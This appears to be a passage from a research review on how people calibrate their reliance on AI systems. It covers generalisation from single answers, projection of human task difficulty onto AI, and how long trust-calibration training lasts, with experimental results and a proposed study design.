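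The items here differed in how much people knew about them. People judged the AI's answers correctly on nearly all the ordinary shapes and 90% of the common animals, but on only about half of the unfamiliar items. The AI was 80% accurate on the first ten items, 20% on the next ten and 80% on the last ten.

People were more likely to accept the AI's answer on an unfamiliar item if it had just been right about a familiar one. The odds of agreement were 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals. For someone who would otherwise agree half the time, the chance of agreement rises to about 62% for shapes and 61% for animals.

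Using familiar items in this way was sensible in this experiment, because the AI's accuracy on both kinds of item fell and recovered together. Every ten items included five of each kind, so the AI must have been right on most of the unfamiliar ones in the first and last sets and wrong on most of them in the middle set. A person who accepted all its answers on unfamiliar items in the first and last sets and rejected them all in the middle set would have judged at least 60% of them correctly. Participants judged only about 50% correctly, no better than guessing. Apparently they responded too weakly to the AI's accuracy on familiar items, or too much to the latest item, for it to help.

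Pareek and colleagues point out that the same strategy can lead to unwarranted trust or distrust when an AI's accuracy differs between familiar and unfamiliar items. For example, people would trust an AI too much on unfamiliar items if it were good only at familiar ones. The experiment did not include such an AI, so it doesn't show whether people would eventually stop generalising from the items they could check. They would have had little reason to stop without feedback.

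Before the AI's accuracy recovered, some participants saw a message from it. One version said that the underlying model had been updated. By the end, people who saw that version trusted the AI about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than people who saw no message, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups. They also trusted it more than participants had before its accuracy fell. The announcement may have persuaded them that the AI's poor record came from an older model and no longer applied.

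### From one AI to another

According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of *One Bad Apple* (2024), Richardson and colleagues had people use several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

A similar effect occurs in moral judgment. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found that an immoral act by one AI changed people's moral judgments of AI systems in general, while an immoral act by one human assistant did not change their judgments of humans in general. This result concerns blame and moral standing, so it doesn't show that people lower their estimates of other systems' accuracy.

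An AI system's past record provides less specific evidence for spillover between systems than for carry-over within one system. When the clerk's software moves from forms to letters, the same model may be doing both, and its record with forms is evidence about that model. If the office instead buys a letter-writing system from another vendor, the first system's record is evidence only about AI systems in general.

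How much that should matter depends on how much she already knows about them. Suppose she is unsure of the average accuracy of such systems, with a standard deviation of τ, and individual systems vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ. If one system turns out to be *g* points worse than she expected, she should lower her estimate for another by:

*g* × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 10 points, a system that is 20 points worse than expected should lower her estimate for the next one by 10 points. If she has used many systems and σ is still 10 points but τ is only 3, her estimate should fall by less than 2 points. A newcomer who gives up on AI after one bad system may therefore be overreacting less than an experienced user who does so.

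## Judging an AI's untested abilities by similarity and difficulty

The clerk may judge the software's letters by one striking answer instead of its whole record. Suppose it misreads a date on a clearly printed form. She might expect wrong dates in its letters, because both jobs involve dates. She might also decide that it can't write a letter, because she finds reading a date easier than writing a letter.

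### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a single answer. Let *b*(*x* | *f*) be a person's belief that a model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. The *human generalization function*, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), gives the same belief after the person has seen the model's answer to another question, *x*′. The effect of seeing that answer is the posterior belief minus the prior:

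Δ(*x* | *x*′, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

These beliefs matter because they determine what people ask a model to do. On a benchmark, every model faces the same questions, so a model that gets more of them right always scores higher. In ordinary use, a model's success rate is:

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *t* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *h* is how often the person gives the model question *x*. A better model has a higher *t* on some questions, but its success rate can still be lower if it leads people to choose questions it answers incorrectly.

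In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all their maths questions. If they have 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. A user who gives the weaker model only arithmetic gets 100 right answers from it and does the 200 calculus questions themselves. If they get more than half of those right, they end up with more correct answers than the user of the stronger model.

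To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues showed online participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used mostly those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 judgements.

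They then tested how well different methods predicted whether people would change their estimates. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Knowing only whether the model's first answer was right | 0.60 |
| Also knowing whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 0.64 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the judgements | 0.79 |
| BERT, trained on the judgements | 0.81 |

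People's generalisations are therefore fairly predictable, though probably less so than the 0.81 suggests. The test left out the ambiguous pairs in the middle of BERT's ranking, because two-thirds of its 492 pairs came from the 1% ranked most likely to change people's minds and the rest from the 1% ranked least likely. GPT-4's low score is weak evidence that larger models are worse at predicting people's generalisations, because GPT-4 was given only ten examples, while BERT was trained on 18,480.

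BERT predicts that people change their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of random pairs) than after a right one (32%). An error in chemistry lowers their expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy doesn't change their expectations for arithmetic. Difficulty also matters, since a right answer to a basic question about colour barely affects expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to affect them.

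### Do better models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues also compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each belief *b* earns:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score. A larger *α* penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. Each *α* corresponds to a person who uses the model only when their belief exceeds *α*/(1 + *α*). GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at a threshold of 50% (0.569), but the worst at 99% (0.379), behind even the small model Alpaca 7B (0.392). The researchers conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

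The arithmetic example shows that this can happen, but the scores are weak evidence that it does. At the 99% threshold, *α* is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted, on average, that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of getting those questions right and Alpaca roughly 61%. The score also leaves out how many questions each model got wrong, and someone who required 99% confidence would not use a model they thought had a 62% chance. Still, the comparison suggests that GPT-4's errors were no easier to foresee than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model.

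In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues told participants that the answers came from either humans or AI systems, but not which. Participants' confidence predicted how the humans would do on the next question better than it predicted how the language models would do.

### Easy mistakes and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose an explanation, which they first put forward in 2024. They suggest that people judge an AI by an *ability model* that suits human beings. In this model, the chance of success, *p*(*θ*, *δ*), rises with an agent's general ability *θ* and falls with a task's difficulty *δ*. A standard version from educational testing is:

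*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

In such a model, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, because able people rarely fail easy tasks. Succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one.

People also have to decide how difficult a task is for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they mix its difficulty for humans, *δ*ₕ, with its true difficulty for the AI, *δ*ₐ:

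perceived difficulty = *λδ*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ₐ

They call this *human projection*. When *λ* is 1, people assume that whatever is hard for humans is equally hard for the AI.

Suppose an AI's success on a question is unrelated to how hard humans find it. The AI is equally likely to be a strong system that gets 90% of all questions right or a weak one that gets 50% right. Someone who projects human difficulty onto the AI expects the same averages, but thinks a strong system would get 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones right, and a weak system 80% and 20%. They then see the AI answer a single question.

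| What the AI did | Correct forecast, any question | Projected forecast, easy questions | Projected forecast, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | 89% | 51% |
| Failed an easy question | 57% | 82% | 26% |
| Failed a hard question | 57% | 83% | 31% |
| Got an easy question right | 76% | 90% | 54% |
| Got a hard question right | 76% | 94% | 70% |

After the AI fails an easy question, the correct probability that it is the strong system is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. A person who projects calculates 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or 9%. Either calculation should lower a person's opinion of the AI, but only the correct forecast is the same for easy and hard questions.

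Projecting can cause both under-reliance and over-reliance. Suppose a person working alone gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right. They should use the AI only for hard questions, whichever of its answers they have seen. If they project after seeing it fail an easy question, they will stop using it altogether and get 17 fewer right per 100 hard questions. If they project after seeing it get a hard question right, they will use it for everything and get 14 fewer right per 100 easy questions.

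### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test whether people project difficulty, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its accuracy was not significantly related to how difficult the problems were for humans.

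In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on ten problems each, and another 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, the first group expected ChatGPT's accuracy to fall by 3.2 points, and the second expected a person's to fall by about 6.6.

On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, almost exactly its true accuracy. But they expected about 90% accuracy on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when its accuracy was about the same on both, an error that measuring only average beliefs would have missed.

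The slope for ChatGPT may be shallower because people only partly project human difficulty onto it, or because they treat it as they would a person who is very good at mathematics. The second explanation fits the estimates of the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans. Their slope for humans was almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT, a fall of 3.5 points per 10. This comparison is imperfect, because estimates that are high throughout have less room to vary.

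After making these predictions, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one more hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then estimated again. A success raised their estimate more when the solved problem was harder, by an extra 1.6 points for every 10 points of difficulty. A failure lowered their estimate less when the failed problem was harder, by 0.8 points less for every 10 points of difficulty. Both patterns fit the ability model, though difficulty had only a small effect after a failure. The easy and hard failures in the experiment were about 68 points apart in difficulty, which changes the drop in the estimate by only about 5 points.

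### All-or-nothing use, and an attempt to correct it

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that more experience may not correct such beliefs. They consider someone who fully projects human difficulty and can use an AI for an easy task, a hard task, both or neither. Using it for only one task is never stable. If the AI outperforms people on that task, the person concludes that it is more able than people and starts using it for the other task too. If it does worse than people, the person stops using it. Never using the AI is always stable, because the person sees no results that could change their mind.

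As an AI improves, projection should therefore delay its adoption and then cause people to use it too widely. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a less human presentation would reduce this overuse. Some participants saw "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose sample answer appeared as if someone were typing it. Others saw a nameless "black box". The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants made 60 practice choices between a human and the AI, and saw after each one whether it had succeeded. They then decided whether a human or the AI should solve ten final problems of each kind.

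| Final choice | Expected correct answers, out of 20 | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |

The people who saw the black box were less likely than the other group to use the AI, but only on problems where it was worse than humans. On hard problems, close to nine in ten people in both groups used it. General distrust of the black box therefore cannot easily explain the difference. The people who saw it had become better at telling where to rely on the AI.

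The evidence that people made better choices is weaker than the evidence that they over-used the AI less. In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants were also less likely to use the black box for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The improvement in choices therefore comes from 117 people who had this extra help. Over-use also did fairly little harm here, as it reduced the score by 1.2 correct answers out of 20, while using humans for everything would have reduced it by 4.3.

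### Strange answers to parents' questions

Projection can also apply to how an AI misunderstands a question. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. At the time, Dewey matched each question against a set of prepared questions and displayed an answer that people had checked in advance. The answers were therefore sound, but some were for a different question from the one the user had asked.

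Suppose a parent asks which car seat to buy. An answer about where to install one doesn't help, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers selected five pairs of answers from real conversations. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, and parents had rated them equally useless but not equally reasonable as misunderstandings.

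They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Of these people, 451 saw the more reasonable useless answers and 454 saw the stranger ones. The stranger answers lowered people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could take a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable useless answers, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones.

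In the three weeks after the experiment, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot. Because these counts are so small, the choice of link is stronger evidence than later use.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction to strange errors a mistake, because Dewey was highly accurate overall and did not measure similarity the way people do. People who gave up on it may therefore have under-relied on a good source. But Dewey's measure of similarity was related to the human one, so strange errors could still be a sign of poor matching. To find out, researchers would have to check whether chatbots that make stranger errors also make more errors overall. The parents who chose the articles may not have lost much, since the articles were also good.

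### Do current models find the same things hard?

Projecting human difficulty onto an AI is a mistake only to the extent that different things are difficult for AI systems and for people. ChatGPT 3.5's results on one mathematics test are a poor guide to that difference today. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, with real students on four exams. It ranked the questions by difficulty for the models and for the students, then correlated the two rankings.

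| Exam | Rank correlation | Of the hardest third for students, share that over 90% of models got right | Of the easiest third, share that most models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low partly because the models did so well. Over 90% of them solved about three-quarters of the medical questions, which left little variation in their results to compare with the students'. The models almost never failed together on questions that students found easy. On exams like these, people who assume that an AI struggles with the same questions as humans will be roughly right about easy questions and too pessimistic about hard ones, so the main risk is under-reliance. However, these figures would not reveal an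 easy question that only one model got wrong, which matters because most people use only one or two models.

Other studies find correlations of similar size. *RIDE* (2025) reports 0.34 for 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 on the New York Times's Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. But the models missed "data", "loll" and "acai" 94% to 98% of the time, although 83% to 91% of human players found them.

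In programming, human difficulty is a much better guide. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the pass rates of AI models and students on exam problems, though its significance level implies only about eight problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts an AI's success from the time *t* that a task takes skilled people:

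chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the length of task that the AI completes half the time, and *β* is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the AI should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones. The researchers found that this curve fitted fairly well. It has the same form as the ability model, with human time as the measure of difficulty, so people who judge an AI's chance of success on software tasks by how hard the tasks are for humans are using roughly the right model.

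The relationship between what people find hard and what AI finds hard is weaker when an AI has to operate a computer through its screen. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76% of the tasks that would take a skilled person over two hours were also hard for AI agents, but so were 44% of those that would take under 30 minutes. Some visual tasks nearly reverse the human order of difficulty. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used picture puzzles such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Fable 5 did very well on tests of reasoning and coding, so anyone who judged its programming by these puzzles would have badly underestimated it.

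Projection is therefore a reasonable starting point, but its usefulness depends on the kind of task. If human and AI difficulty vary equally and have a correlation of *ρ*, a person who knows nothing else should set *λ* at about *ρ*, measuring difficulty from the average. That would make *λ* around 0.1 to 0.4 for exam questions and considerably higher for software. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. They point out that a person who started without assumptions and learned about each task separately would avoid its mistakes but might learn too slowly to benefit from the AI.

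Success on a hard exam question can also mislead people about whether a model can apply the concept being tested. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an exam designed for people tests a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. A student who correctly answers certain questions about a concept can usually apply it, but the researchers found that models often could not. Their result concerns applying a concept, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that models are good at answering exam questions.

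### Changing the user or the AI

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI's usefulness depends on whether people can identify the areas where it is reliable, as well as on its average quality. The black-box presentation helped people identify these areas in one experiment. Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest simple disclaimers about the pattern of an AI's performance, but they did not test any. Given the evidence about current models, a general warning that the tasks hard for AI differ from those hard for people would be misleading for software tasks, so a disclaimer would have to name the kinds of task where human difficulty predicts AI performance poorly.

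Developers could instead change which errors an AI makes. Interviewed in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux proposes training models to maximise a success rate that gives more weight to the errors people infer the most from. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) similarly calls for systems whose failures people can understand and anticipate. Changing the errors could reduce under-reliance after strange mistakes, but it could also remove a useful warning. If a developer trained away an AI's mistakes on easy tasks but not on hard ones, people who project human difficulty onto the AI would expect it to do better on hard tasks too, even though it had not improved at them.

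## How long trained calibration lasts

Suppose the clerk has learned to check stamped forms and trust the software on the rest. She could lose this habit if her office stopped telling her which answers were right, if she took her three months' leave and forgot it, or if the software read stamped forms correctly for weeks and checking them began to seem pointless.

A user's reliance on the software could drift from what she was taught when feedback stops, when time passes, or when her experience contradicts the lesson, so these cases are easy to confuse. If feedback stops or time passes, she has learned nothing new about the software and should keep her rule, though a long absence leaves more time for an update that makes the rule obsolete. If her experience contradicts the lesson, she may be right to change her mind.

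Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, uses the Beta-binomial rule to describe how a stated accuracy loses its influence. The rule treats the statement as equivalent to some number of past cases. Someone who is told that an AI is 80% accurate and then sees 20 correct answers in a row should estimate 93% if the statement counts as 10 cases, and 83% if it counts as 100. An AI that was 80% accurate would produce such a run only about once in 90 attempts, so a warning can lose its effect because people are learning. Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations.

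### What an introduction leaves behind

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) separated what people hear about an AI beforehand from what they see it do. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group's introduction contained no examples. Another group saw a confident prediction and an unconfident one, and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Three more groups saw examples but were not told this.

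Disclosing the limitation raised trust. People who had learned about it rated their trust in individual predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who had seen no examples. Suresh and colleagues had also found that information about a system made people trust it more.

Ventura and colleagues did not detect any fading of this six-point gap over the 15 cases. However, their estimate of the change has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so they could have missed the loss of most of the gap. People never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had little reason to revise their opinion. The study therefore tests whether a lesson lasts without feedback, over a session that averaged 34 minutes. It measured only the trust people reported.

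A warning in Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments affected behaviour for a similarly short time. Students sorted simulated tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from an AI that was always wrong on one kind of sample. Errors on those samples rose during the task among students told nothing about the AI's accuracy, but stayed about level among those who had read at the start that 20% of its recommendations were wrong. Over the whole AI-assisted phase, the unwarned students misclassified 29% of these samples and the warned students 13%.

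### Practice with failures

Being told that an AI can fail may leave a weaker impression than seeing it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All the students were told that the aid could fail, but only half practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults.

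In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures, so the effect of practice lasted through nine correct alarms. At the next missed fault the groups were almost equal, at 22% and 18%, presumably because the warned students had now seen a failure themselves.

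The lesson also carried over poorly to a different kind of error. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a similar simulation to track what participants learned from the aid's errors over a longer period. For half of the 88 participants, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

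Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not return to its old level. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the lesson had largely worn off. In the two-hour version, people who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and neither figure changed significantly over that time. At the final failure, 2 of the 44 people who had already experienced an error accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

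Both of the people who were caught out had seen 20 correct diagnoses since the early failure, rather than five. That might mean their calibration had faded, but two people are too few to tell. Counting how often people check can also overstate how much calibration survives. Of the 11 people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen.

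The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong. These experiments suggest that practice with failures can still make people do so less often, at least within a session.

### Limitations that never appear

Lessons that people have only read may not last as well. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which drivers read the owner's manual for adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. They then drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. They forgot limitations that they had read about but never encountered on the road.

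Drivers can easily read too much into a series of drives without trouble. Suppose a car's manual describes a limitation that causes trouble on one drive in a hundred. Even if the manual is right, ten drives without trouble are about 90% likely, so they should barely change a driver's mind. If the situation the manual describes never arose, they are no evidence at all. The clerk would make the same mistake if she ignored a note about handwriting because the software had done well on print.

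Beggiato and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of the loss was due to time, because the drivers had both two months to forget the manual and ten uneventful drives that seemed to contradict it. Separating the effect of time from that of the drives would require a group that waited two months without driving.

### After a break of days or weeks

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, measured trust before and after each of five simulated drives, with breaks of one or two days between drives. They chose this break length because most forgetting occurs within about 30 hours. Average trust rose slightly during most drives and fell slightly over the breaks, and the later drops were smaller.

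In one of the two studies, the car prompted the driver to take over in five situations per drive that it could not handle. Drivers in that study rated their trust in the car at 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 in the other study, where the car had no such limits. But their trust was already significantly lower before the first drive, and the studies recruited people separately, months apart, so experiencing the limits cannot explain the whole difference. Every drive also refreshed what people knew, so the breaks between drives tested memory over only a day or two.

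Research on misinformation has tested people after longer delays. According to Trattner's review, corrections, media-literacy training and similar measures help people deal with false claims, but in studies that followed up, the benefits faded within weeks or months. Rules for judging claims about medical treatments lasted longer, still helping people a year after they learned them from school lessons or a podcast. So a rule about where an AI fails might last too, though people would have to recognise when it applied.

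A person's own skill may change after calibration training. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tested people over four weeks. During that time, their unaided accuracy on new items, measured after they had used the AI in the same session, fell by about 15 points. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the AI caused the decline. But if people do lose skill, they can misjudge when to rely on an AI even if they remember its accuracy perfectly. Someone who is right 90% of the time should generally overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time, but should generally follow it if their own accuracy has fallen to 70%.

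Observing AI users for longer is not enough to show how long the effects of training last. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. But nobody received training, and the study had no control group. The number of respondents also went from 21 to 36 to 23 as people left and joined, so a change between surveys could reflect a change in who answered.

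### Why inherited errors are different

People can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used the same tissue-sorting task, again with an AI that was always wrong on one kind of sample, and then switched the AI off. In their second experiment, people who had worked with the AI misclassified 35% of those samples while it was on and 18% afterwards. People who worked alone throughout misclassified 6% and 5% in the same two periods.

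The errors also carried over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. People who had used the AI sorted 58% of these in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who had not used it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also finds that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased. But in the tissue experiments, people worked without the AI immediately after working with it, so the results don't show whether the errors would last a week.

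These persistent errors are not evidence that calibration lasts, because calibration means knowing when to follow the AI, and once the AI is off there is no advice to follow or reject. The errors reflect a way of sorting tissue. A person could keep sorting that way after forgetting how accurate the AI was, or stop and still trust the AI as much as before. Researchers could find out whether people had learned when to follow the AI only by switching it back on.

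In Vicente and Matute's 2026 data, good overall calibration didn't protect students from the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on 17% of samples. Students who had been told nothing about its accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, while those who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time estimated 27%. Yet after the AI was gone, the students who had been told nothing misclassified more of the affected samples (19% versus 7%), although this difference was not statistically significant.

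### An experiment that would answer the question

Few experiments have tested trained reliance after a delay. The closest ones either tested people on the day of the lesson or kept giving them new experience between tests.

| Experiment | Time from lesson to test | Participants lost | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventura and colleagues | Same session | None reported | Stated trust and estimated accuracy |
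| Bahner and colleagues | Same session | 1 of 24 | Checking and missed faults |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Same session | None reported | Stated trust, checking and wrong diagnoses accepted |
| Nkusi and colleagues | 1–2 days between drives | 10 of 55, three for missing a session | Stated trust, gaze and response to a failure |

A better experiment would randomly assign people to see the same AI answers with or without feedback. Some people in each group would take a test immediately, and others only after two weeks. The test would give no feedback and would include the kinds of input used in training and new kinds, with the AI sometimes right and sometimes wrong on each. People would answer before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers could measure their unaided skill and their reliance separately. The AI would stay the same.

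Some of the participants who wait would spend the two weeks using the AI on cases it gets right, and the rest wouldn't use it at all. This would separate forgetting from new learning. If only the first group lost what they learned in training, the likely cause would be seeing the AI succeed.

Different people should take the immediate and delayed tests, because taking the first is practice for the second. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for measuring what people can do after working with an AI, therefore recommends randomly deciding who takes an early test. It suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days, with new items, and cautions that a one-week test doesn't establish effects over months.

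The result to compare is discrimination, measured here as how often people follow right advice minus how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose the untrained group's figures are the same on both dates:

| Group | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Trained, tested at once | 75% | 30% | 45 points |
| Trained, two weeks later, outcome A | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
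| Trained, two weeks later, outcome B | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

Training added 30 points of discrimination. In outcome A, people have kept 10 of those points, a third of the gain. In outcome B, they have kept none, although they reject wrong advice as often as they did on the day of training. They have become warier of all advice, which a test containing only wrong advice would not have shown.

If training improves discrimination by half a standard deviation and half of that improvement fades, such an experiment would need about 500 people in each of the four main groups, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fading. Comparing old inputs with new ones, or adding the group that keeps using the AI, would require more people.

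Dropout can be kept low in a study with several sessions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models that used reminders and paid $20 an hour, 999 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session also completed the other four. But even a loss of 10% can bias the results if the people who leave differ from those who stay. If those who return follow wrong advice half the time, the rate for the full group could be anywhere from 45% to 55%.

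Employers could run a simpler version at work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately weakening an AI's advice to see whether people follow it on problems they would solve better alone. A drill that people notice also teaches them something new, since in Reichenbach and colleagues' study a single failure changed how carefully participants checked for the rest of the session. To learn how long the original training lasts, an employer should therefore test some staff after two weeks and others after three months, and count only the result of each person's first drill.
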